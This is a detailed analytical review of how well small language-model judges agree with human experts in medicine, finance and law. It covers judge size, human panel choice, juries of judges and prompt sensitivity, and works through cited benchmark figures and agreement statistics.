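Atla describes agreement with experts as "dramatically improved" in its abstract, but reports a gain of 5 to 10 percentage points in the body of the report. The gain was smallest in finance, where Selene Mini was still wrong on more than a quarter of the answers.

Atla reports accuracy but not kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa can still be calculated for FinanceBench if exactly half of the answers contain invented content, because chance agreement is then 50% however often the judge flags an answer. Selene Mini's accuracy of 0.717 gives a kappa of (0.717 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.43, which is just inside the range conventionally called "moderate". The base model's kappa is 0.33.

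The medical scores are harder to interpret because Atla doesn't give the share of "yes" and "no" labels. The diagnosis question appears to have a yes/no answer. If its labels are balanced, Selene Mini's 0.62 corresponds to a kappa of 0.24, and the base model's 0.51 is about chance. But if 62% of the labels were "yes", a judge that always answered "yes" would match Selene Mini's score. For terminology, most labels are probably "no" because Johri and colleagues told the patient model to speak plainly, so a judge that always answered "no" might do well.

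Atla doesn't report how well physicians agree with each other either, so it is unclear how close 0.62 comes to that level. It also compared Selene Mini only with its base model here, although its main benchmark table included GPT-4o-mini and other small judges. If the HaluBench version is the right one, Lynx, a judge of the same size, scored 74.3% against Selene Mini's 71.7%. The difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so the two judges may be equally good. Patronus AI built Lynx specifically to detect hallucinations, whereas Selene Mini is a general judge.

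Selene Mini did better than its base model on all four questions, in two fields that its developers describe as outside the training data. This is evidence that Atla's training helped, and it makes Selene Mini the better choice of the two for similar work. Before relying on it without human review, a team would still need to test it on its own material with its own experts.

### Comparisons with physicians

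*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models as judges of answers to questions about medical images. The test used 1,026 image-question pairs covering 13 parts of the body, and 12 models generated the answers. Three general practitioners with four to five years of experience compared two answers to each question on six criteria, including accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness. A judge that guessed would match the doctors' choices about half the time.

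| Judge | Parameters | Match with the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | not public | 68.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 72 billion | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 billion | 65.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8 billion | 62.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B after judge training (imitation) | 7 billion | 57.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision (medical model) | 7 billion | 55.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7 billion | 52.2% |
| Molmo-7B | 7 billion | 51.2% |

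The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the bottom two models may have done no better than chance. Size mattered less than model generation: Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well as a previous-generation model with ten times as many parameters. Medical training didn't help much, as the four specialised models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 51% and 56%. Even o1's score corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.38.

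Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 10,000 further questions. Training it to imitate the output of the 72-billion-parameter version raised its score by 5.3 points. DPO, with that output as the good example and a 2-billion-parameter model's output as the bad one, raised it by 2.8 points. The researchers call the improvement substantial, but the smaller gain could be due to chance, and the training examples came from other models rather than doctors.

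The benchmark is a limited test of small judges. Ding and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five small models had failed to answer, so they selected material on which small models do badly. A judge can also fail because it misreads the image, and such failures are little evidence of how well it judges text. The doctors were general practitioners, although the images included eye scans and tissue samples that specialists would normally interpret.

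The benchmark also lacks a usable measure of agreement between doctors to serve as a ceiling for the models' scores. Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer in a check of 84 uncertain cases, but that is inevitable with three people and two options. The reported scores need some caution too, because many of those for heart images are even whole percentages, such as 52% and 54%, which are possible with 50 pairs but not with the stated 80. GPT-4o's overall score of 52.1% doesn't match the 56.3% average of its scores for the 13 parts of the body.

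Text-only judges have done better on simpler medical tasks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies and reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured work, such as checking documentation against yes/no criteria. On complex reasoning, judges agreed with physicians almost as often as physicians agreed with one another. Agreement on hard medical questions may therefore be low for any judge, because agreement among physicians is low too. These results combine different families of models, so they don't show how well small judges perform.

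Other recent comparisons are less favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study of real patient cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. In a second study it cites, the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and combining the judges' verdicts helped little. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a judge against physicians on each criterion separately. Selene Mini's medical results support that advice, because its average of 0.74 doesn't describe its performance on any of the three questions.

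High raw agreement can also hide poor judgment when one label is much more common than the other. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a test of five open models on 270 medical questions, in which agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 across eight aspects of safety. A 70-billion-parameter medical model reached 0.89 agreement on whether an answer left out something important.

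*MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, shows how to check for this problem. It tested candidate judges on 6,853 items that physicians had labelled by whether an answer met a rubric criterion. The physicians had marked most criteria as met, so a judge that always said "met" would have scored well. The paper therefore also measured how often each judge recognised the criteria that physicians had marked as *not* met. The largest open models were too lenient overall, while GPT-5 was too strict and marked criteria as met almost 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did. The chosen judge, gpt-oss-120b, was 3.8 points too strict. It has about 120 billion parameters, so it is far from small, but it can still be run privately.

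### Comparisons in finance

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,635 requests that violate professional ethics in finance, law or medicine. In one example, the user asks whether an adviser may delay reporting a client's loss because the market might recover. A small model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and a large one, Claude 3.5, each score every response from 1, for a clear refusal, to 5, for full compliance, and the final score is the average of the two.

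To check the jury, Hui and colleagues asked human annotators to score each of five models' responses to 25 of the finance requests. The average difference between the human and jury scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.3 points across the five models. The researchers conclude that automated scoring closely approximates expert judgment.

That conclusion is too strong, especially for a small judge. The check doesn't report Gemma's scores separately. If Claude matched the annotators exactly and Gemma scored 0.6 points too high, the jury would be only 0.3 points off. If the reported difference is signed, errors in opposite directions could also cancel out. The task is also fairly easy, because recognising a flat refusal takes no financial training. The jury matched the annotators exactly on LLaMA Guard, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, but a judge that gave every refusal a 1 would have matched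 them too.

The benchmark's annotators had at least a bachelor's degree, had taken relevant coursework and had passed an ethics quiz, but they didn't need a professional licence. Hui and colleagues did not repeat the check for law or medicine.

Small models have shown more promise in checking answers against company filings. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) describes PHANTOM, a benchmark that uses four types of document that companies file with US regulators. Llama 3.3 70B wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated answers, and experts validated some of the items. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on similar data made it substantially better at detecting hallucinations. Longer documents made detection harder, which matters because PHANTOM's original passages have about 500 tokens, while an annual report can run to hundreds of pages.

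### Comparisons in law

Legal studies have mainly tested large judges. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to assess cases about freedom of expression from the European Court of Human Rights. The court considers in four steps whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared 60 of the model's assessments with the court's reasoning and rated how thoroughly each covered the steps. Three frontier models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, also acted as judges, following the same instructions as the students.

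The judges agreed with one another more than the students did. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles several raters and ordered scales, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. The judges' scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because their scores follow a pattern of their own rather than human judgment.

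The students' low agreement weakens that conclusion. If 0.09 is taken as the reliability of one student's scores, the standard formula gives the average of three students a reliability of

$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

Even an ideal rater would then correlate with the students' average at only about $\sqrt{0.23}$, or 0.48. A fourth, similar student would reach about 0.14, lower than any of the three judges. This estimate is rough because differences in strictness affect alpha but not correlation. Still, the study doesn't show that a judge would be a worse rater than another student. Raina and colleagues point out that alpha is low partly because nearly all the ratings were near the top of the scale, and the students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time.

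The judges also matched the students 96–98% of the time on whether each step was present. But almost every assessment contained all four steps, so a judge that marked every step as present would have matched them about as often.

The researchers' close reading of individual cases shows more clearly what legal expertise adds. In one case, about printouts and photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner, the court accepted that checking large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages would overburden prison staff, and it treated these pages differently from published books. GPT-5.4 missed this practical reasoning. It also gave a vague answer on whether the restriction was lawful, a question on which the court always reaches a firm conclusion. The students generally found the largest shortcomings in the final step, necessity, but in two of the three prompt settings the model judges gave their lowest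 scores to the third step.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested grading by a language model on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Three models took the exam: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the 11-billion-parameter Polish model Bielik. Another language model's grading diverged substantially from the assessments of experienced chamber members. On the multiple-choice part, the three candidates scored 70 to 74 points, while the examiners expected more than 90%. The result concerns one exam and doesn't show how a judge's size affects its grading.

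### Reference answers and rubrics

A reference answer should make judging easier for a small model, which then only has to check whether two texts agree instead of relying on its own knowledge to determine whether a statement is true. CRAFT-MD, for example, gives a grader model the chatbot's diagnosis and the correct one, and the grader decides whether they are names for the same disease.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) also uses a small judge, with 4 billion parameters, to compare answers about medical images with the correct answers. The paper argues that a judge's reliability depends more on how the task is set up than on the judge's size. The validation set had 125 answers with expert labels, including 55 on which judges had disagreed, so some cases remain difficult even with a reference answer.

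The Lynx results are better evidence of what a small judge can do when given the right information. Lynx's accuracy was 97.7% on questions about Covid-19 research and 88.4% on biomedical abstracts, compared with 74.3% on financial documents and 64.8% on DROP, a reading test that includes passages about history and American football. The judge may be able to find a stated fact in a passage but struggle when it has to count, calculate or combine figures, as many DROP and finance questions require. This explanation is more likely than a lack of specialised knowledge, which should have made biomedicine harder than football. The false answers may also be harder to spot in some datasets than in others.

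A source passage therefore helps most when it states the answer directly. If the answer is a financial ratio, the judge may still have to calculate it, and a reference answer with the correct figure could remove that step.

Rubrics can also help a judge by listing what a good answer must contain. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* cites a study in which rubrics written for each question worked better than general ones, with GPT-4-Turbo reaching a correlation of 0.63 with human scores on BiGGen-Bench. Atla reports 0.584 for Selene Mini on the same benchmark. The two tests may have used different set-ups, but the figures suggest that a small judge with detailed criteria can come fairly close to a large one. However, BiGGen-Bench covers general tasks, so these results don't show that a rubric can replace medical or legal training.

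In law, Raina and colleagues cite GreekBarBench, a benchmark based on the Greek bar exam, on which judges matched experts only when given rubrics linked to specific passages in expert-annotated answers. They also cite LeMAJ, which splits a legal answer into separate points and judges each one without a reference answer. This improved the correlation with experts. In medicine, *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* gives its judge reasoning steps that experts wrote for 500 questions in ten areas, so the judge can check a model's reasoning as well as its answer.

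Detailed guidance doesn't guarantee agreement, even for large judges. In the human-rights study, the judges had the court's reasoning as a reference, but their scores still correlated only weakly with the students'. In the *MAM-AI* tests, GPT-5 used a rubric but was still much stricter than the physicians. A criterion such as "explains the risks" doesn't specify how much explanation is enough, so the rubric's author and the judge may apply different standards.

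None of these studies tests the same small judge on the same expert-labelled items with and without a reference. That comparison would show how much of the gap comes from missing knowledge and how much from weak reasoning. For now, the evidence for using small judges is stronger for checking answers against a short source text or a known correct answer than for assessing open-ended professional advice.

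References and rubrics also add back some of the cost that a small judge is supposed to save. Hui and colleagues spent more than $18,000 on annotation for their 2,635 requests, about $7 each. That may be affordable for a fixed test set, but a chatbot that answers new questions every day has no expert-written reference for most of them. One alternative is for the judge to look up relevant documents before giving its verdict, as in eight of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review. Another is ARES, which *Beyond Binary Detection* describes as a way to train lightweight judges from a small set of human annotations.

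## Experiments that vary the judge's size or the human panel

When a model judge disagrees with a panel of physicians or lawyers, the judge may be too small, or the panel may value things that a judge of any size would miss. Tests that use different models on different datasets can't separate these explanations, but some experiments change only the judge's size or only the human panel.

### How agreement grows with size

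Narayanan varied both the judge's size and the human panel using SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 summarisation systems from the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, had rated every summary using the same instructions. The judges were six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all given the same prompts.

The table shows how each judge's scores correlate with the experts' average rating and, in the last column, with the crowd's. The bottom row gives the correlation of one human rater with the rest of the same panel.

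| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean, experts | Mean, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.099 | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.288 | 0.133 | 0.031 |
| 1.5B | 0.378 | 0.425 | 0.355 | 0.461 | 0.405 | 0.019 |
| 3B | 0.229 | 0.433 | 0.206 | 0.418 | 0.321 | 0.052 |
| 7B | 0.373 | 0.637 | 0.393 | 0.531 | 0.484 | 0.053 |
| 14B | 0.476 | 0.641 | 0.265 | 0.572 | 0.489 | 0.035 |
| 32B | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 | 0.550 | 0.039 |
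| One human rater | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.794 | 0.595 | 0.761 | 0.622 |

Agreement with the experts rises from 0.133 to 0.550 as the judge gets larger, but the 7-billion-parameter judge already reaches 0.484. The largest judge, more than four times that size, improves mainly on coherence and does slightly worse on factual consistency.

Even the largest judge scores far below a single expert, who reaches 0.761. It seems to match an expert on relevance (0.594 against 0.595), but this comparison slightly favours the judge. Its scores are compared with the average of three experts, while each expert's scores are compared with the noisier average of the other two. Against the average of two experts, the judge would reach about 0.56.

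The 3-billion judge does worse than the 1.5-billion one on every quality except consistency. Narayanan attributes this dip to prompt sensitivity but didn't test other wordings. Results from Laddha and colleagues, who also compared small judges with SummEval's experts, support the idea that the dip has little to do with size. In their tests, the correlation for Qwen2.5 models rises steadily from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters:

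| Model family | 0.6–1B | 1.5–1.7B | 3–4B | 7–8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | −0.02 | – | 0.10 | 0.38 | – |
| Qwen2.5 | – | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.36 | – |
| Qwen3 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Phi-4 (without extra reasoning training) | – | – | 0.42 | – | 0.57 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has the largest mean squared error of the 16 judges in the study, 3.9, which means that its scores are typically about two points off on a five-point scale.

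The table also shows that a newer model can outscore a larger, older one. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scores 0.51, well above Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and the larger Qwen3 models score barely higher. Below about 1 billion parameters, scores are close to random.

The scoring method also matters. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has a correlation of 0.48 in Narayanan's experiment and 0.36 in Laddha and colleagues' tests. Narayanan's scores are probability-weighted averages, whereas Laddha and colleagues let the judge write at length before giving whole-number scores. The prompts also differed, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but it is about twice as large as the gain from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

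*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with a larger difference in size. The study tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human ratings, and tried several kinds of prompt on three datasets that were hard for the models. For translations from Chinese to English, Llama 3.1's correlation with professional raters was 0.02 at 8 billion parameters and 0.14 at 70 billion. With four worked examples in the prompt, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.14. The examples removed the larger model's advantage, but both correlations were still too low for either model to be a good judge of translation.

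Other studies are more favourable to large judges. On debate speeches, *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that agreement with people generally rises with size, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning made some smaller judges worse. Han and colleagues compared 54 judges with human annotators and classed 23 as human-like, meaning their agreement with people was within one standard deviation of the human average. They conclude that size isn't the deciding factor, but their best human-like open models have 30 to 72 billion parameters. The conclusion therefore applies to differences among fairly large models and offers little support for small ones.

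Size seems to matter least when the judge is given the correct answer. Laddha and colleagues asked judges whether another model's answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were right. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was correct in 87.8% of cases and the 14-billion-parameter version in 89.5%, each at its better setting.

Part of this plateau may come from errors in the answer key. A program extracted each answer and marked it, and wherever the program made a mistake, a judge that marked the answer correctly would be counted as wrong. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, six judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% when they reasoned first. Such different models probably wouldn't fail equally often at comparing an answer with the correct one.

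### Experts and crowdworkers on the same summaries

No amount of size improved agreement with SummEval's crowdworkers. The average correlation stayed between 0.019 and 0.053 for all six of Narayanan's judges.

The crowdworkers weren't rating at random. One crowdworker's scores correlate at 0.62 with the average of the other four, and on relevance crowdworkers agree with each other slightly more than the experts do. The experts' average predicts the crowd's ratings as poorly as the judges do, with correlations of 0.006 to 0.072, so a judge that agreed perfectly with the experts would still look useless if it were compared only with the crowd's ratings.

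Narayanan used a variance test to find out what each panel was responding to. It measures how much of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between the 16 summarisation systems:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_s n_s(\bar{y}_s - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the rating of summary $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the average of all ratings, and $\bar{y}_s$ is the average for the $n_s$ summaries from system $s$. $\eta^2$ ranges from 0, when every system has the same average, to 1, when ratings differ only between systems. Random ratings would give about 15/1,599, or 0.009, because the 16 system averages would still differ a little by chance.

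| Ratings | Share explained by the system | Share explained by the article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| 32B judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowdworkers' ratings don't distinguish between the systems at all. The ratings vary by article, so the crowdworkers must have responded to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. Their ratings therefore can't show which system writes better summaries, which is the benchmark's main purpose.

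The largest judge separates the systems more sharply than the experts do. Some systems write longer summaries, and the judge's scores depend partly on length, but this explains only a little of the separation. After Narayanan removed the influence of length, the judge's average $\eta^2$ fell from 0.395 to 0.369.

The usual correction for noise in human ratings doesn't reveal the problem. Researchers divide the measured correlation by $\sqrt{R_k}$, the correlation that an ideal rater would reach:

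$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R_k}}$$

For coherence, the reliability is 0.79 for the three experts and 0.83 for the five crowdworkers. Correcting for reliability raises the 32-billion-parameter judge's correlation with the experts from 0.568 to 0.64, and its correlation with the crowdworkers from 0.030 to 0.033. Someone who saw only the crowdworkers' results would conclude that their ratings were sound and the judge was bad. High reliability means that the raters share a standard, but that standard may not be the quality of the summary.

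Narayanan also ruled out a halo effect, in which crowdworkers let a general impression influence all four ratings. If they had, their overall scores should have followed the experts', but the correlation was only 0.068. The cause remains unknown. The crowdworkers had passed a screening and earned an average of 12 dollars an hour, and they rated in a single round, while the experts could revise their ratings. The result therefore doesn't show that crowdworkers are poor raters in general.

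The experiment covers one dataset, one model family and one prompt template. It is hard to repeat on other data because few datasets keep ratings from two separate groups for the same items. Narayanan checked 13 resources and found only SummEval suitable. A 2021 machine translation study made a similar comparison and found that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked translation systems quite differently.

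Bavaresco and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with all their models agreeing more with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings. But the two groups mostly rated different material, so the difference may come from the task rather than the raters' expertise. For example, non-experts judged whether a reply fitted a conversation, while experts scored translations. Narayanan's comparison avoids this problem because both panels rated the same summaries, though it can't show which pattern is more common.

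An agreement figure therefore depends on both the judge and the human panel. The same 32-billion-parameter judge has a correlation of 0.55 with one group of raters and 0.04 with another. A useful report would identify the raters, describe how they worked and check that their ratings distinguish between the items the judge is meant to compare.

Bavaresco and colleagues also found that every model they tested agreed better with people about human-written text than about machine-generated text, which is what judges usually grade.

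### Comparing a judge with one person

Even with a named panel, the human ceiling depends on how researchers calculate it. Bavaresco and colleagues compare each rater with the average of all raters, including that rater, which raises the ceiling. If three people gave unrelated scores, each person's scores would still correlate at $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, with the average of all three.

This may explain a strange result for Topical Chat, a set of conversations. The three raters barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08), yet the estimated ceiling for graded ratings is 0.56. Most of that ceiling is probably an artifact of the calculation, so GPT-4o's 0.26 may not be as poor as it looks in comparison. Narayanan's method avoids this error by comparing each rater only with the others.

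Other methods can make a judge look too good. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines judges of code summaries, commit messages (notes that describe a change to a program) and code readability. It groups items by how much people agreed on them and compares the judge with a held-out person in each group. Overall, the best judges from the original studies scored below that person. The way the ratings were selected and pooled had made GPT-4-turbo appear to do better than people on disputed code summaries. A control that used only human ratings produced the same apparent advantage.

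Disagreement among people also limits how well any judge can score. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and the judge did better where they agreed more. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items. The judge's agreement with them on those items was 0.93 for a two-way label but only 0.63 on the full rating scale, so human disagreement can't explain all of its errors.

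Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, scored people and judges the same way. Six volunteers compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. They then removed the volunteer who agreed least with the others. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa that gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks an answer.

The remaining five volunteers scored between 0.30 and 0.41 against one another, and the six judges scored between 0.21 and 0.32 against the volunteers. The best judge was within the human range, but that range was low, mainly because the volunteers disagreed about when to call a tie. When neither the judge nor the volunteer called a tie, they agreed in 69–75% of cases. Removing the least typical volunteer probably raised the human scores somewhat.

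That judge was DiffusionGemma, a diffusion language model, which fills in a block of text over several passes instead of writing one token at a time. It and the runner-up, Gemma 4 26B, were the smallest models of known size in the test, and they scored above a model with 120 billion parameters. Each uses only 3.8 billion parameters per token, which reduces computation, but has to keep all 25 billion in memory, so neither is a small judge. The ranking is uncertain because the scores have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06.

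### Self-consistency and agreement

Tiwari's two local judges repeated their own scores far more reliably than they matched the nine human raters. The table gives fuller results for the 300 GPT-2 answers, which the raters and judges scored from 0 to 100.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
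| 95% confidence interval | 0.145–0.405 | 0.178–0.491 |
| Average error (points) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average bias (points) | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The confidence intervals for the correlations overlap widely, so Qwen's higher correlation may be due to chance. Its smaller average error is a much clearer advantage. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with the human average, so agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is right.

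Results also depended on the type of question. Both judges did best on factual knowledge, with correlations of 0.59 for Llama and 0.68 for Qwen. Both did poorly on reasoning and writing, where neither exceeded 0.16. In mathematics, Qwen reached 0.51 and Llama 0.03. Each category has 60 answers, so these figures are rough.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. First, the answers came from a weak model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and half of them were no longer than 77 characters. A judge that is too generous to such answers might do better with the long, mostly competent answers of a modern chatbot, or it might miss their subtler mistakes. Second, the raters agreed unusually closely for people scoring writing on a 100-point scale. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, compared with 0.45 to 0.90 for SummEval's experts, depending on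 which quality they rated. The answers may have been so plainly good or bad that the raters had little to dispute. That would make the judges' low correlations more worrying, but it would also make this panel a poor guide to tasks on which people differ.

Casu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different setting. They asked their judges for each verdict twice at a temperature of 0.7, which allows random variation. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its verdict in only 81% of cases and Gemma 4 26B in 96%, yet both had an agreement score of 0.30 with the volunteers. DiffusionGemma was the most consistent judge, at 97%, but its agreement score was only 0.32. The comparison is loose because the researchers measured consistency and agreement on different questions.

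Self-consistency is still worth checking, since a judge whose verdicts vary at random can't be accurate every time. But rerunning the same judge mostly removes random variation and leaves a constant bias, such as Llama's extra 23 points, unchanged.

### Whether several judges are better than one

If judges make different mistakes, a vote should cancel some of them out. Suppose three judges are each right 89% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority is then right with probability

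$$0.89^3 + 3 \times 0.89^2 \times 0.11 \approx 0.97$$

Laddha and colleagues tried all ten juries of three drawn from their five best judges, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters. The best jury reached 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. The 0.06-point gain is smaller than the 0.12-point standard error, and using a jury means running three models. The judges evidently got the same items wrong. If some of these "errors" are really mistakes in the answer key, voting could not remove them.

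Letting judges debate their verdicts lowered their scores. Three copies of Qwen3 4B, running at different temperatures, scored 87.0% after a debate, while one copy alone scored 87.8%. A debate between Qwen3 4B and two smaller models scored 84.5%. When the copies of Qwen3 4B disagreed at the start, a judge with the right verdict changed it in 35–40% of cases. A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" leaves little to discuss, so debate may work better for open-ended grading.

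Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured shared errors on a larger scale. They used three sets of questions about inferences between sentences, on which many people had given different labels. The aim was to predict how people's labels were distributed. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, the expected squared error of one randomly chosen person is

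$$1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.54$$

With $m$ people the error falls to $0.54/m$. A panel of judges with an error of 0.18 would therefore be worth three people.

By this measure, 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 people, depending on the question set. Adding more judges of the same kind would raise the figure to 4.0 at most. Choosing different judges worked better. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker ones that made different errors raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

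Tests with graded scores also show small gains from simple averaging. *CultureConverse* (2026), on cultural advice in East and Southeast Asia, compares 11 judges with all 165 possible panels of three. The best panel had an average error of 0.540 points, against 0.581 for the best single judge, GPT-5 mini. But the panel's score was within one point of the human score in only 86.4% of cases, against 90.1% for GPT-5 mini. Picking the best of 165 panels also favours the panels, since one is likely to do well by luck.

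An earlier panel of three models, PoLL (2024), did better than a single large judge at lower cost. However, it included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, commercial models that users can't run on their own machines, so its results don't show that several small local judges can replace a large one.

A panel can do better if it gives more weight to the judges most likely to be right. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict when each of ten judges would agree with people, based on features such as the text's length and topic. For each item, their system picks the judges with the best predicted agreement and weights their scores. Its scores for whether answers were faithful to their source documents had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge. A plain average of all ten reached only 0.58 because it included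 the weaker judges.

Most of the ten judges were large. The method needs human ratings for training, which would add to the cost of a small judge, and its benefits carried over only partly to subjects outside the training data. The system also learns the standards of whoever supplied the ratings. Some of the ratings came from SummEval, where training on the crowdworkers' ratings would teach it quite different standards from training on the experts'.

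## Experiments that reword or reformat the judge's prompt

Narayanan blamed prompt sensitivity for the low scores of one 3-billion-parameter judge but didn't try other wordings. Researchers test such explanations by changing only the instructions and keeping the items fixed. If a judge gives a summary 4 out of 5 under one wording and 3 under another that means the same, its score depends partly on the phrasing. The size of the measured effect depends on the metric, and the most common metric can miss the effect entirely.

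### Three measures of prompt sensitivity

The simplest measure is the spread in a judge's accuracy when researchers run the same test under several templates. If a judge scores 89% under both of two templates on a test with two possible answers, it makes 11 mistakes per 100 items with each template, but the mistakes may be on different items.

| Per 100 items | Same mistakes under both | Unrelated mistakes | No shared mistakes |
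|---|---|---|---|
| Right under both templates | 89 | 79 | 78 |
| Right under A only | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Right under B only | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Wrong under both | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Verdicts that differ | 0 | 20 | 22 |

In general, if the accuracies are $a$ and $b$, both at least 50%, the share $d$ of items with different verdicts lies in the range

$$|a-b| \;\le\; d \;\le\; (1-a)+(1-b)$$

A judge's accuracy can therefore stay the same while a new template changes its individual verdicts. These changes may not matter to someone who only wants an average over thousands of items, because they cancel out. But if someone uses the judge to block individual responses, a new template could reverse up to 22% of those decisions.

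*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five large judges on the same items under five wordings of each prompt. On three datasets with human scores, the default wording's correlation with those scores was within 0.02 of the best wording's, but individual verdicts varied a great deal between wordings. The judges' agreement with themselves across wordings averaged 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, compared with 0.89 when the wording stayed the same. Ten people who rated answers under the same set of wordings reached 0.80.

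Counting the verdicts that flip between wordings reveals changes that the spread in accuracy misses, but the count also includes random flips. In the same study, raising the temperature to 0.7 lowered agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt to 0.39, about as low as agreement between different wordings at a temperature near zero. Unless the same prompt is also run repeatedly, random flips can therefore be mistaken for effects of the wording.

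The third measure subtracts that noise. The researcher runs each prompt twice and compares the judge's agreement with itself on the repeats with its agreement across wordings:

$$L = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{across}}$$

If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of verdict $k$ under the two wordings, two runs with different wordings agree with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$, and two runs with the first wording agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. Averaging the repeats over both wordings gives an expected loss of

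$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

The loss is zero when both wordings produce the same probabilities, however random the verdicts are. Because the difference in probabilities is squared, small shifts in a noisy judge are hard to see. If a judge answers "yes" 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under the other, the loss is only 0.01. At temperature zero, the same judge would always answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and the loss would be 1. A small loss is therefore reassuring only if the judge also gives consistent verdicts when the same prompt is repeated.

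None of the three measures shows whether a verdict is right.

### Selene Mini's format test

Atla used the first measure, running Selene Mini and its base model on RewardBench's response pairs under several prompt formats. *Atla Selene Mini* mentions six formats but names only five: the original, markdown, JSON, PrePair and simplified instructions.

The Markdown and JSON versions keep nearly the same instructions but change the layout. The simplified version shortens and rewords the rules. PrePair changes both the format and the procedure by asking the judge to list the pros and cons of each response before choosing.

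Selene Mini was more accurate than its base model in every format, and its accuracy varied little between formats. This is evidence that the gain from training doesn't depend on one template, probably because Atla had put its training data into a variety of templates. Atla concludes that irrelevant changes to the prompt don't degrade Selene Mini's performance, which is true of its average accuracy on this test.

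The test doesn't show how many verdicts changed between formats. Selene Mini scored 89.1% on RewardBench, so two formats with that accuracy could still disagree on almost 22% of the pairs. The base model scored 75.0%, so its verdicts could differ on up to half of them. Selene Mini's higher accuracy lowers the maximum possible disagreement, but the actual disagreement for either model could be anywhere up to its limit.

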